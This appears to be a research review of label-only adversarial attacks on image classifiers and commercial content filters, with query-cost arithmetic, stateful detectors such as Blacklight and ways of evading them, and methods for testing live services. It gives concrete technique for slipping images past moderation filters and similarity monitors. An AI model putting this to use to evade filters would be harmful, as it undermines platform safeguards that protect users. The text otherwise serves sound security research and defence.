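The tester measures g(v) by binary search. Suppose the label is correct at r = 0, changes at r = 0.3, and is still wrong at r = 1. The tester queries the midpoint of the remaining range each time.

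| Query | r | Label | The boundary lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | wrong | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | correct | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | wrong | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.2813 | correct | 0.2813 and 0.3125 |
| 6 | 0.2969 | correct | 0.2969 and 0.3125 |
| 7 | 0.3047 | wrong | 0.2969 and 0.3047 |
| 8 | 0.3008 | wrong | 0.2969 and 0.3008 |

Each query halves the range, so after eight queries it is 1/256 wide. That is slightly less than 1/255, the gap between neighbouring brightness levels in an ordinary digital image, so further queries would add little.

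The search assumes that the label changes only once along the line. If it changes more than once, the tester may find a crossing that is not the nearest. The measured distance is then an upper limit on g(v), which is good enough for an attack because the image at that distance still fools the classifier.

The two-pixel example shows how much the direction matters. Suppose a filter blocks an image when f = 0.6 + 0.3a − 0.1b is at least 0.62, and the original image is again a = b = 0.5, with a score of 0.7. The score reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.4 if the tester lowers both pixels equally, but at 0.2 if the tester lowers a and raises b.

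### Choosing the next direction

Label-only attacks differ mainly in how they look for a better direction.

*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017) introduced **Boundary Attack** as the first effective label-only attack that worked on many kinds of model and on complex natural images. The tester starts with an image that the classifier already gets wrong, which may look nothing like the original. The tester then takes a small random step along the boundary and a small step towards the original, and queries the classifier with the result. If the label is still wrong, the tester continues from the new image. If not, the tester goes back and tries another random step. The step sizes change as the attack proceeds. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) classes the method as a random walk. Its weakness is that the tester learns almost nothing from a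 failed step about where to go next.

**OPT**, from 2019, applies the idea behind the score estimator to the distance g. The tester measures g(v), changes the direction to v + τu, where τ is a small number and u is random, and measures the distance again. If the distance shrinks, turning toward u helped. Averaging over many random u gives an estimate of the gradient of g. But each measurement needs a binary search, so even a single comparison takes many queries.

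**Sign-OPT**, published a year later, determines only whether the distance to the boundary has become shorter or longer, which takes one query. The tester moves the old distance along the new direction and checks the label. If it has changed, the boundary is nearer in the new direction. Liu and colleagues give 200 random directions as the usual number for one estimate. Sign-OPT needs 200 queries for these comparisons, whereas eight-query binary searches would need 1,600. OPT would often need more precision than eight queries give.

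**HopSkipJump** estimates the slope of the boundary. In the two-pixel example, suppose the tester has reached the boundary at a = 0.3, b = 0.7. The tester then takes a step of 0.01 in each of four directions and records the labels.

| Step direction | Score (hidden from the tester) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.622 | blocked |
| (1, −1) | 0.624 | blocked |
| (−1, 1) | 0.616 | passed |
| (−1, −1) | 0.618 | passed |

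The tester adds the directions that passed, subtracts those that were blocked, and divides by four. The result, (−1, 0), is a step that lowers a and leaves b unchanged. The score falls fastest in the direction (−0.3, 0.1), so the estimate is close but misses the smaller effect of b. With labels alone, four queries gave only the larger component of the gradient, which four queries with scores had given exactly. More steps at other angles would improve the estimate. The tester then moves in the estimated direction, away from the boundary, and uses a binary search to return to it at a point nearer the original.

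**RayS** uses no gradients. The tester considers only directions in which every pixel moves by the same amount, up or down. The distance to the boundary then equals the largest change to any pixel, which is how most of these studies measure perturbation size. The tester begins by raising every pixel, then reverses the direction for half of them and keeps the reversal if the boundary is nearer in the new direction. The tester then tries the other half, followed by quarters, eighths and smaller blocks. The first six rounds test only 126 reversals, whereas testing every value in a large photograph separately would take hundreds of thousands. Large blocks work because the gradient often has the same sign at neighbouring pixels.

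In RayS, the tester still uses binary searches to find exact distances. *ADBA* (2024) avoids many of these searches by comparing two reversals at the same distance. If only one changes the label, it is the better one, and the tester doesn't need to locate either boundary exactly. If both change the label, the tester reduces the distance until one of them no longer does.

The table compares how these attacks use their queries, with the score estimator for reference.

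| Attack | What the tester learns | How it spends queries |
|---|---|---|
| Score estimator | The slope of the score along each random direction | Two per direction, about 100 per estimate |
| Boundary Attack | Whether one trial image still fools the classifier | One per trial, and failed trials are mostly wasted |
| OPT | How much the distance changes with the direction | A binary search for every direction |
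| Sign-OPT | Whether the distance becomes shorter or longer | One per direction, about 200 per estimate, plus searches to measure progress |
| HopSkipJump | Which side of the boundary each small step lands on | One per step, plus a binary search to return to the boundary |
| RayS | Whether reversing a block of pixels brings the boundary nearer | Tests of smaller and smaller blocks, plus binary searches for exact distances |
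| ADBA | Which of two reversals works at the same distance | Two per pair, and more only if both work |

None of these attacks needs to recover the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues cite earlier findings that an attack can succeed more than 70% of the time if it gets the signs right for only the most influential 20% to 30% of the gradient's values. A good initial guess can therefore save most of the work of estimating the gradient.

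### The 2026 attack: a better place to start

Earlier label-only attacks started from random noise, an unrelated image or a uniform change to every pixel. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed to derive the starting direction from the image itself, without any queries. They use the same mathematics as JPEG compression, which describes each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns, from smooth shading to fine detail. The procedure is as follows:

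1. Divide the image into square blocks, for example 8 by 8 pixels, and calculate the strength of each wave pattern in each block.
2. For each pattern, calculate how much its strength varies from block to block.
3. Add random noise to the patterns, with the most noise in those that vary most.
4. Convert the result back into an image, and record only whether each pixel value went up or down.

In photographs, smooth patterns usually vary more than fine detail, so the resulting direction consists of patches in which neighbouring pixels change the same way.

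With the new direction, the tester starts much closer to the point where the label changes. On ResNet-50, a standard laboratory model, the label changed at an average distance of 0.078 along this direction, compared with 0.354 for ADBA's uniform start and 0.363 for one kind of random noise.

The researchers say the starting direction works because classifiers are most sensitive to the patterns that vary most in natural images, but their evidence is mixed. They measured the correlation between sensitivity and variation separately for brightness and for two colour channels. For a vision transformer, a newer type of image model, the correlation was above 0.8 in all three. For ResNet-50 it was above 0.9 in the colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, which they report matters far more than colour to every model they tested. The starting direction clearly works on ResNet-50, but probably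 not for the reason they give.

From this start, the tester improves the direction by reversing blocks of pixels, much as in ADBA, but chooses the blocks differently. RayS and ADBA cut the image into equal parts, which may split a patch in two or join patches that should move in different directions. Liu and colleagues keep each run of same-sign pixels together. A photograph with about 150,000 values then has between 6,000 and 20,000 runs, depending on the block size. The full attack also tries a second start made with coloured squares and keeps whichever start reaches the boundary sooner.

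The experiments show that the new start and the new search depend on each other. The table gives success rates for a vision transformer and an adversarially trained network, with a limit of 500 queries.

| Start and search | Vision transformer | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform start, ADBA's search | 75.5% | 45.0% |
| New start, ADBA's search | 77.0% | 37.0% |
| Uniform start, new search | 75.5% | 45.0% |
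| New start, new search | 85.5% | 50.5% |

With a uniform start there are no patches to follow, so the new search behaves like ADBA's. Adding the new start to ADBA's search helps little on the transformer and hurts on the other network, presumably because equal blocks break up the new start's patches. The full attack's advantage over ADBA is largest when few queries are allowed. On ResNet-50 it succeeded on 55% of images within 50 queries, against 22.5% for ADBA, but both reached 100% by 5,000 queries.

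### Results on live services

Liu and colleagues then attacked image-labelling services from Google, Baidu, Tencent and Imagga. They used photographs from ImageNet and compared their attack only with ADBA, because commercial queries are expensive. The table shows the version that chooses its block size separately for each image. A second version used the fixed block size with the best average success rate, which gave it some advantage because that size was chosen in hindsight.

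| Service | Limit per pixel | ADBA: success | ADBA: mean queries | 2026 attack: success | 2026 attack: mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.05 | 53% | 28 | 100% | 19 |
| Google | 0.1 | 68% | 26 | 100% | 16 |
| Baidu | 0.05 | 65% | 26 | 90% | 20 |
| Baidu | 0.1 | 80% | 27 | 99% | 16 |
| Tencent | 0.05 | 33% | 26 | 75% | 20 |
| Tencent | 0.1 | 56% | 35 | 97% | 16 |
| Imagga | 0.05 | 83% | 105 | 100% | 20 |
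| Imagga | 0.1 | 99% | 70 | 100% | 16 |

The averages count only successful attacks. ADBA failed on nearly half of the Google images at the smaller limit, and its average of 28 excludes the queries it used on those images. The true saving in queries is therefore probably larger than the table shows.

Success on these services seems to have depended mostly on the starting direction. Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries per image on standard models, and the attacks here averaged between 16 and 20. Most successful attacks must have ended soon after that choice, before the search for a better direction had got far.

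In the Google results, the attacks that took 20,000 queries in 2017 and 500 in 2019 had to produce a chosen label, while the 2026 attack, which took 19, succeeds with any wrong label. The figures therefore don't show a fall in the number of queries needed for the same task. Liu and colleagues say that aiming for a chosen label is much harder and that their starting direction may not help much with it.

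Counting any wrong label also makes success rates harder to interpret. Labelling services often have several names for the same thing, such as "skiing" and "ski" in Google's answer for the skiers. If the top label changes from one to the other, the attack formally counts as a success even though the label still means the same thing. Ilyas and colleagues avoided this problem in their attack on the rifle photograph by treating all labels similar to "gun" as one. A tester who repeats the 2026 experiment should also group similar labels.

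Comparing the new method with simple edits would also be useful. Juuti and colleagues note that rotating or shifting an image is often enough to fool a classifier when the attacker will accept any wrong label. ADBA is a strong baseline among optimised attacks, but the comparison with it can't show whether the new method beats a small rotation on these four services.

Even with these reservations, the results suggest that providers cannot rely on hiding scores to stop attacks. Google's service returned scores in 2017 and 2019, and both earlier attacks on it used them or at least had access to them. The 2026 attack used only labels. Liu and colleagues also report that a version of the attack with added random noise evaded a laboratory defence that looks for suspiciously similar queries.

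Label-only attacks may now need few enough queries for the small seller with ten uploads per product. With changes limited to 0.1, the version with a fixed block size needed a median of 4 queries on Imagga, 7 on Google and Baidu, and 14 on Tencent. But the seller's task is harder than changing a general label. Any of a labelling service's many wrong answers counts as a success, while the marketplace's filter may have only two classes, so the seller has to get the picture accepted as harmless. A change of 0.1 is also about 25 brightness levels out of 255, which a buyer may well notice on a plain background.

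## What queries cost and how providers detect them

Researchers usually compare label-only attacks by the number of queries they need. That works for a labelling service that charges the same price for every image, but not for a social network's content filter, where only some queries are penalized. The network posts pictures that the filter accepts. If the filter classifies a picture as indecent, the network blocks it, records a violation and, after a few more violations, suspends the account. An attack that needs 300 queries and triggers 20 violations may therefore be more practical than one that needs 200 and triggers 150.

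Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, charge separately for flagged queries:

cost = Q × b + F × c

Here Q is the total number of queries, F is the number the filter flags, b is the base cost of each query, and c is the extra cost of each flag. The base cost covers fees, bandwidth and waiting time. The extra cost comes mainly from replacing suspended accounts.

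### How many flags the standard attacks raise

Debenedetti and colleagues ran five label-only attacks on ResNet-50 and counted the queries each needed to shrink the typical change in the image to a set size. ImageNet has no forbidden classes, so they treated each original image's class as the one the filter flags.

| Attack | Size of change | Total queries | Flagged queries | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
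| OPT | Length 10 | 9,731 | 4,975 | 51% |
| Boundary Attack | Length 10 | 4,555 | 3,843 | 84% |
| Sign-OPT | Length 10 | 2,873 | 1,528 | 53% |
| HopSkipJump | Length 10 | 1,752 | 953 | 54% |
| HopSkipJump | Largest entry 8/255 | 3,591 | 1,789 | 50% |
| RayS | Largest entry 8/255 | 328 | 244 | 74% |

In every case, at least half of the queries raised a flag, after rounding. Boundary Attack needs less than half as many queries as OPT but raises 77% as many flags, so it loses most of its advantage if the attacker needs to limit flags rather than queries.

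Score-based attacks probably trigger more flags, because they usually start from the forbidden picture itself and stay on the flagged side of the boundary until they succeed. Using a ready-made substitute model avoids flags during the search, but training one on the target's answers doesn't, because the training set has to include examples that the target flags.

### The egg-dropping problem

In a well-known puzzle, a person must find the highest floor of a building from which an egg can fall without breaking. With plenty of eggs, the quickest method is a binary search, which starts at the middle floor and breaks an egg on about half the drops. With only one egg, the person must start at the bottom and go up one floor at a time until it breaks.

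Measuring the distance to a filter's decision boundary has the same structure as the egg-drop problem. The tester has a picture that the filter accepts and wants to move it as close as possible to the forbidden original. An accepted picture corresponds to an egg that survives the drop, and a flagged picture corresponds to one that breaks.

The binary search in the last section used eight queries, three of which were flagged, to locate a boundary at a distance of 0.3 to within 1/256. A one-sided search would start at a distance of 1, where the filter accepts the picture, and move in by 1/256 at a time until the first flag. A two-stage search would move in by 1/16 at a time until the first flag, go back one step, and then move in by 1/256 at a time until the second flag.

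| Search | Queries | Flagged | Cheapest when a flag adds the cost of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 8 | 3 | Fewer than 8 queries |
| Two-stage | 16 | 2 | 8 to 164 queries |
| One-sided | 180 | 1 | More than 164 queries |

This saving applies only when the attack measures distances. Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump use most of their queries on single yes-or-no tests of random directions. About half of these tests raise a flag whatever the attacker does, because the attacker doesn't yet know which side of the boundary a direction leads to. The attacker therefore gets about two yes-or-no answers per flag. In the one-sided search, a single flag identifies one position among 256, which provides as much information as eight yes-or-no answers.

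One-sided searches change the ranking of the attacks. They reduce OPT's flags from 4,975 to 686, fewer than ordinary HopSkipJump's 953, but increase its accepted queries about 350-fold, to roughly 1.7 million. Compared with HopSkipJump, OPT then makes about 6,300 extra queries for each flag it avoids, which few attackers would find worthwhile.

The change to RayS is much more practical. Debenedetti and colleagues gave it two-stage searches and let each search stop once the distance had fallen by a tenth, which often avoids the last flag. This version raised 1.77 times fewer flags than the original and sent 8% fewer accepted queries, so it improves on the original however flags are weighted against accepted queries.

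### A test on a commercial filter

They also tested RayS on a commercial filter for nudity and adult content. To avoid collecting new indecent pictures, they used 200 ImageNet photographs that another classifier had labelled as indecent with high confidence. The filter rates each picture from 1 to 5, and they counted a 4 or 5 as a flag. They aimed for a median change of 32/255 per pixel, which is noticeable but leaves the content recognisable.

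Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which the filter flagged 172. The version with one-sided searches needed 311, of which the filter flagged 79. (The paper also says that total queries rose by a factor of 1.21, but these counts give 1.38.) With the base cost set to 1, the formula gives these totals:

| Extra cost of a flag | Ordinary RayS | One-sided RayS |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 311 |
| 1 | 397 | 390 |
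| 10 | 1,945 | 1,101 |

The two attacks cost the same when 225 + 172c = 311 + 79c, which gives c = 86/93, or about 0.92. The one-sided version is cheaper once a flag adds about the price of one more query. The tested service charged the same for every query, so c was zero for its direct customers and ordinary RayS was cheaper. On a social network using the same filter, c would be far higher.

### Pricing a provider's own limits

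A provider can use this arithmetic to see how much its rules limit an attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues report that in October 2023 Meta restricted an account for a day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, and Facebook allowed 1,000 photographs in an album. Twitter allowed 2,400 posts a day and suspended accounts after "repeated violations", which they guess means five to ten.

They estimate from these rules that one flagged query is as bad for an attacker as 1,000 to 10,000 ordinary queries. The upper end looks too high because the estimate assumes an attack that lasts only a few days. Twitter's limits allow 240 to 480 posts a day for each permitted violation, so 1,000 posts would take two to four days, but 10,000 would take three to six weeks.

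If an attacker abandons each account after seven flags, ordinary RayS uses 25 accounts on the commercial filter and the one-sided version uses 12. The provider could cancel that advantage with an upload limit only by capping each account at about 12 pictures, which no photo service could do. Upload limits work much better against the modified OPT attack, whose 1.7 million queries would take one account nearly 700 days at 2,400 a day.

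The provider could suspend accounts after three flags instead of seven. The one-sided attacker would then need 27 accounts rather than 12, but the provider would also suspend more honest users. Suppose the filter flags one innocent photograph in 1,000, and a user uploads 1,000 of them. If the errors are independent, the user has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of reaching seven flags and about a 1 in 12 chance of reaching three. Real errors tend to cluster, so the risk would probably be higher for a swimming teacher and lower for a landscape photographer.

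In *Rewriting the Budget*, Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) criticise the earlier work for counting only flagged queries. They estimate that the modified HopSkipJump attack in that work sends about a million accepted queries for every 100 flagged ones. If an attacker replaces each account after ten violations or when it reaches the daily limit of 2,400 posts, the flagged queries use up ten accounts and the accepted queries about 400. An attacker who waits for the daily limit to reset would need fewer accounts, but the attack would take much longer.

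One proposed method adjusts the search to the ratio between the cost of a flagged query and the cost of an accepted one. If a flagged query costs three times as much, the attacker tests a point a quarter of the way from the accepted end of the range, then repeats this on the remaining range. The method is a binary search when the costs are equal, and becomes a one-sided search when flagged queries cost far more than accepted ones. At a ratio of 1,000, a binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method.

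Salmani and colleagues also modify the random tests in HopSkipJump, rather than replacing them with distance measurements. The attacker takes the test steps from a point further inside the accepted region, so fewer of them raise a flag. The attacker then gives the flagged answers more weight to correct for the shift. The full method reduced total cost by up to 40% in some settings. Because an attacker can adapt to any ratio, a provider that changes its limits should recalculate using the attack with the lowest total cost under the new limits.

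### Rate limits and hidden scores

A rate limit has to allow for the heaviest honest user, so it is often too loose to stop an attack. Google's vision service allowed 1,800 queries a minute in 2019, according to *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019). At that rate, a 20,000-query attack takes about 11 minutes. A much lower limit would stop the attack, but it would also stop a customer from sorting an archive of old photographs.

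Providers can also hide the scores, round them or add noise to them. This stops the simplest score-based attacks, but the attacks on four live services in the last section succeeded using only labels. Hiding or altering the scores also hurts customers who use them to decide which pictures a person should check.

An attacker who can't see the scores may still have other sources of information. Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Mancini (2025), in *Behavior-Aware and Generalizable Defense Against Black-Box Adversarial Attacks for ML-Based IDS*, point out that an attacker may learn about a network intrusion detector from its response time or its use of computing resources. They propose making small changes to selected traffic features when the system detects signs of probing, to mislead the attacker. They report that this doesn't reduce the detector's accuracy, but warn that other defences that alter the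 input can.

### Detecting attacks from similar queries

Attacks that learn from the system's answers send many slightly different versions of one picture. In stateful detection, the provider records queries and looks for this pattern.

In the 2019 design by Chen and colleagues, a neural network converts each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures get similar numbers. The system calculates the average distance between each new query and the 50 nearest earlier queries from the same user. If the average is below a threshold, the provider cancels the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of an ordinary collection of small photographs sent in random order.

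In tests of the detector, Boundary Attack needed 14,720 queries and triggered 288 detections, so an attacker would need about 288 accounts to make one adversarial example. That is one detection every 51 queries, almost as fast as the design allows, because the detector needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison and clears the record after each detection. It can't catch an attack that takes fewer than 51 queries. The 2026 label-only attack averaged 16 to 20 queries on commercial services, so this detector would usually have missed it.

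Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that disguise the similarity between queries. The most effective one succeeded 76% of the time but still triggered 97 detections on average. If the provider kept query records for 100 hours, an attacker with one account who avoided each detection by waiting for the records to expire would need over a year to finish the attack. Keeping these records would have cost the provider at most $0.14 per user per month at 2019 prices.

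Honest users could face a much higher risk. If the 0.1% rate applied to every query, a customer who sent 1,000 unrelated photographs would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The true risk would be lower at first, when there are few earlier pictures for a new one to resemble, but higher for anyone whose pictures are naturally alike. Chen and colleagues accept that a real service might need a lower rate.

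*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) deals with some of these problems. It compares queries across all accounts, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. It rounds the pixel values, cuts the picture into overlapping strips, and hashes each strip with a secret value. It keeps 50 of the hashes as a fingerprint and flags the query if more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any earlier query.

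In laboratory tests on four image tasks, Blacklight detected four of the five attacks after an average of two to seven queries, and the fifth, Boundary Attack, after 19 to 48. It wrongly flagged fewer than 0.1% of ordinary pictures. It caught over 95% of the individual queries in the first four attacks. The 2019 design caught under 2% of them because it starts again after each detection. When Blacklight refused to answer the queries it caught, no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

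Refusing to answer also harms honest users least, since they lose only one answer when the system flags them by mistake. Li and colleagues also considered banning accounts and returning misleading answers. A ban would make each mistake more serious, and attackers could continue from other accounts. Misleading answers would take more computing and careful design, and honest customers flagged by mistake would presumably receive them too.

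Blacklight would probably flag a larger share of honest users on some live services than it did in testing, because the test pictures came from standard research collections, in which near-copies are rare. On a marketplace, hundreds of sellers may upload the manufacturer's photograph of the same kettle, each slightly resized or compressed. A system that compares pictures across all accounts could flag most of these uploads.

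Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, raise the same problem for surveillance cameras, which produce long runs of nearly identical frames. Their system first finds groups of similar queries, then checks how the classifier's scores change over time. In an attack, each query depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the scores follow a pattern, which the researchers expect ordinary frames to lack. On mixtures of honest and malicious queries, the system's false-positive rate was 6%, compared with 42% for another recent detector. That is still too high for automatic bans, though it might be acceptable for choosing which accounts a person should review.

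Lee and colleagues report that later attacks have defeated Blacklight and other stateful detectors, and they evaded Blacklight with an attack of their own. A provider can respond by flagging queries that are less alike, but this also catches more honest users. When Li and colleagues lowered the required number of matches from 25 to 15 to catch attacks that make larger changes, false positives rose to 0.74%. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) derive upper limits on how many attacks a broad class of these detectors can catch, so better tuning alone may not solve the problem.

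Stateful detection may still be useful against attackers who are trying to avoid flags. The one-sided search in the egg example sends 180 versions of one picture. The filter flags only one, but a similarity detector would have many similar queries to detect. Debenedetti and colleagues did not include this kind of monitoring in their calculations. If a system monitors both flags and similarity, an attacker who sends more queries to avoid flags is easier to detect by similarity.

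### Testing with monitoring on or off

A test whose accounts are exempt from suspension measures the classifier but can miss much of the deployed system's defense. For example, a social network might use the commercial filter and restrict an account after seven flags. With monitoring off, ordinary RayS reaches its goal after 225 queries. With monitoring on and the flags evenly spread, the network restricts the first account after about nine queries, or about 28 with the one-sided version of RayS.

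A provider that wants to know whether a new classifier is harder to fool should turn off monitoring during the test, because suspending the tester's account early would hide the difference. To learn what an attack would cost a criminal, the provider should leave monitoring on and let the tester use as many accounts as the criminal could afford. Either way, the report should give the numbers of total and flagged queries separately, as Debenedetti and colleagues recommend, so that readers can apply their own prices to each.

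Some providers may prefer to log what their monitoring system would have done during a test without acting on it. This works fairly well for suspensions, because the tester can count afterwards how many accounts the attack would have lost. It works badly for a system like Blacklight that refuses to answer, since each refusal withholds information from the attacker and changes every later query. A tester who receives all the answers may reach an adversarial example that a real attacker would not have found.

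The order of the tests also matters when the system stores fingerprints of earlier queries. If the tester attacks a picture with monitoring in record-only mode and then repeats the attack with monitoring fully on, the system may match the new run's first query to one stored from the earlier run. The tester should use new pictures for the second run or ask the provider to clear the stored fingerprints.

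## Judging whether a result is real

If an attack fools a live photo filter on 60 of 100 pictures, the filter isn't necessarily weak. The provider may have replaced the model halfway through the test, or the filter may get half of those pictures wrong without any attack. A failed attack can also be misleading, because saving and resizing a picture may remove the alteration before the picture reaches the classifier.

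### Silent changes to the model

Commercial classifiers change often, and customers may not hear about it. *Did the Model Change?* (2021) found significant shifts between 2020 and 2021 in 12 of 36 cases involving services from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others. *HAPI* (2022), which covers 2020 to 2022, reports that performance shifted in more than 60% of 63 service-dataset pairs, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. Confidence scores could change while the labels stayed the same. Such a change would disturb a score-based attack, and a tester who checked only the labels would miss it.

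More recently, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tested language models by sending a one-letter prompt every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. They compared the probabilities each model gave to the first piece of its answer. They found 36 likely changes, or between 0.8 and 2.2 per endpoint per year, at six of the ten providers. At those rates, the chance of a change during a 12-day test is 3% to 7%. The researchers inferred the changes statistically, and the providers did not confirm them.

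The tester sends a fixed set of control inputs before the first attack and at least once a day afterwards to detect changes in the classifier, and logs the date and answer of every query. The best controls lie close to the decision boundary. Suppose the provider of the toy spam filter, which blocks messages with a sum of 3 or more, lowers the weight of one suspicious word from 0.5 to 0.4. The message with eight suspicious words falls from 4.0 to 3.9 and stays blocked, so it doesn't reveal the change. A message with six of those words, including the reweighted one, falls from 3.0 to 2.9 and now passes.

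Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, use the same principle on language models. They send random inputs three times each, with the randomness setting at its lowest, and keep those that produce more than one answer. For these inputs the model's two most likely words are nearly tied, so even a tiny change to the model can make one clearly more likely. Finding enough of these inputs took fewer than 1,500 requests on most of the commercial services they tried. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) points out that the tester may have to find new inputs after each change, and uses one fixed set of prompts for every model instead. Having to find new inputs matters much less in a two-week test than in years of monitoring.

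A change may also affect only some queries. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone noticed, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to one model. If each request had the same independent risk, a single control query at that peak would have had a 16% chance of being affected, and ten queries would have had a more than 80% chance of being affected at least once.

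When the controls change, the tester should report the results from before and after the change separately. The picture of skiers fooled Google's classifier in 2017 but not in 2019, and both results were correct at the time.

A tester who buys access through a reseller may be testing the wrong model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined unofficial services that claim to pass queries on to well-known models. It used the statistical test from *Model Equality Testing* (2024), which checks whether two sets of answers come from the same distribution. On two benchmarks, the model one reseller sold as GPT-5 answered differently from the official model. Passing such a test doesn't prove that two models are the same, because the test covers only the sampled questions.

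### Random answers

Identical queries can get different answers even when the model has not changed. Language models usually generate words partly at random. Chauvin and colleagues explain that even the models' internal probabilities vary slightly, depending on which other requests the server is processing and which chip handles the query. Some providers of image classifiers may also add noise as a defence.

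Most attacks stop at the first success, so a random error can pass for a successful attack. If a service mislabels 1% of queries at random, an attack that sends 200 queries has an 87% chance of getting at least one wrong label, even if its alterations do nothing. The tester should therefore send the final picture again, perhaps 20 times, and count only the new answers. A picture that succeeded by luck will rarely be mislabeled more than once in those 20. If the service stores its answers to identical files, the repeats add no information, so it helps to ask the provider about this first.

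### Files, resizing and compression

An ordinary image file stores each pixel value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a value from 100 to 100.3, the file stores 100 and the change disappears. A laboratory model accepts 100.3 as input, so researchers who never save their images may not notice the problem. They can catch it by saving the image in the format the service accepts, reopening it, and measuring the perturbation size on that version.

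In *Preprocessors Matter! Realistic Decision-Based Attacks on Machine Learning Systems* (2022), Sitawarin, Tramèr and Carlini measured how much preprocessing interferes with label-only attacks. They attacked a standard laboratory classifier, first alone and then behind common preprocessing steps. The table gives the average perturbation length HopSkipJump needed to produce any wrong label. The last column is for versions of the attack that account for the preprocessing.

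| Preprocessing | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | not needed |
| Crop from 256 to 224 pixels square | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, keeping one pixel per block | 16.5 | 3.7 |
| Shrink from 1,024 to 224 pixels, blending neighbouring pixels | 25.5 | 6.0 |
| Round to 16 brightness levels | 9.7 | 3.1 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 9.2 | 1.5 |

Sitawarin and colleagues conclude that one preprocessing step can make an attack up to seven times less effective. For resizing, most of that difference comes from the size of the picture. A picture 1,024 pixels square has 21 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels square, so the same average change per pixel makes the perturbation about 4.6 times as long (the square root of 21). Since 3.6 × 4.6 is about 16.5, the average change per pixel in the third row is the same as with no preprocessing. In the fourth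 row it is only about 1.5 times as large. Comparing the two columns is fairer because both measure the same picture, and there the adapted attacks clearly do better. A tester who uses an unadapted attack may therefore conclude that a classifier is robust when the attack was mostly changing pixels that the system discards.

They also show how to work out the preprocessing from labels alone:

1. Use binary searches to find two pictures that differ by one brightness level in one pixel but get different labels. This takes about 40 queries.
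2. Guess the preprocessing, for example "shrink to 224 pixels, blending neighbours".
3. Alter both pictures in a way that the guessed step would cancel out exactly, and send them.
4. If both labels stay the same over several such alterations, accept the guess. After a wrong guess, some of the alteration reaches the classifier, and at least one label is likely to flip because both pictures sit on the decision boundary.

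Identifying the preprocessing used by public models took about 50 queries for common kinds of resizing and 70 for JPEG compression, but 632 on average when the search covered every size from 200 to 800 pixels. A tester with permission can ask the provider instead.

Resizing can also produce a success that has little to do with the classifier. When a system shrinks an image by keeping one pixel in 21, an attacker can hide a different picture in the pixels it keeps. The classifier then labels the hidden picture correctly, so retraining it would not help. The tester can identify these cases by shrinking the image the same way and looking at it. Fixing the resizing step may not be enough either, since *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* found that most existing defences of that step were ineffective against an attack that targets the resizing and the classifier together.

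Papers differ in what they count as an attack surviving compression, so their results need careful reading. In the conclusion of their compression study, Panebianco and colleagues report that their attack succeeded in 89% of cases after JPEG compression, counting every picture for which confidence in the wrong class fell by less than 0.3. By the paper's stricter standard, the figure is 19%. The attack stops as soon as the confidence passes 0.5, so a loss of nearly 0.3 would often undo it. The simplest measure is whether the file still gets the wrong label after compression.

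### Whether laboratory success rates hold

Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022), in *Do Not Overestimate Black-box Attacks*, argue that many published success rates are too high because researchers often alter pictures after resizing them, which assumes that the attacker knows the model's input size. The code for one popular attack also sends pixel values below 0 or above 255, which no real service accepts. They ran three score-based attacks on 1,000 photographs, using up to 1,000 queries each and changing each pixel by at most 0.05, both on local models and through a cloud service that received encoded, full-size pictures. Two of the attacks succeeded much less often on the cloud service, and the third succeeded roughly 5% of the time on both.

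The "cloud service" appears to have been DeepAPI, a server they built to run well-known public models. The experiment is therefore good evidence that encoding and resizing weaken attacks that ignore them, but it doesn't measure Google's or Amazon's defences. *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Brunner, 2022) reports successful attacks on real services from Microsoft, Amazon, Clarifai and Google, which no longer found the pedestrians in altered pictures. The label-only attack from January 2026 also fooled four commercial services on most photographs. A success rate measured in the laboratory is therefore a poor predictor of the rate against any particular service, and can be too high or too low.

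So many researchers stay in the laboratory because testing deployed classifiers is expensive and slow. At about $1 per 1,000 queries, an experiment that sends 1,000 queries for each of 1,000 pictures costs about $1,000. Wu and colleagues give half a second to two seconds for a typical answer, so sending the queries one at a time would take between 6 and 23 days.

### What to compare the attack with

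A success rate means little without baselines. The table shows made-up results for 200 photographs, all saved and uploaded in the same way.

| Version of the photograph | Wrong labels out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 20 |
| Random noise of the same size | 30 |
| Cropped | 80 |
| Optimised attack | 100 |

The classifier mislabels 100 of the 200 attacked photographs, an apparent success rate of 50%, but it mislabels 20 of those 100 even without the attack. Most researchers would leave those 20 out, which makes the rate 80 out of 180, or 44%. Cropping the photographs fools the classifier nearly as often and takes no skill, so the provider should worry about cropping before optimised attacks.

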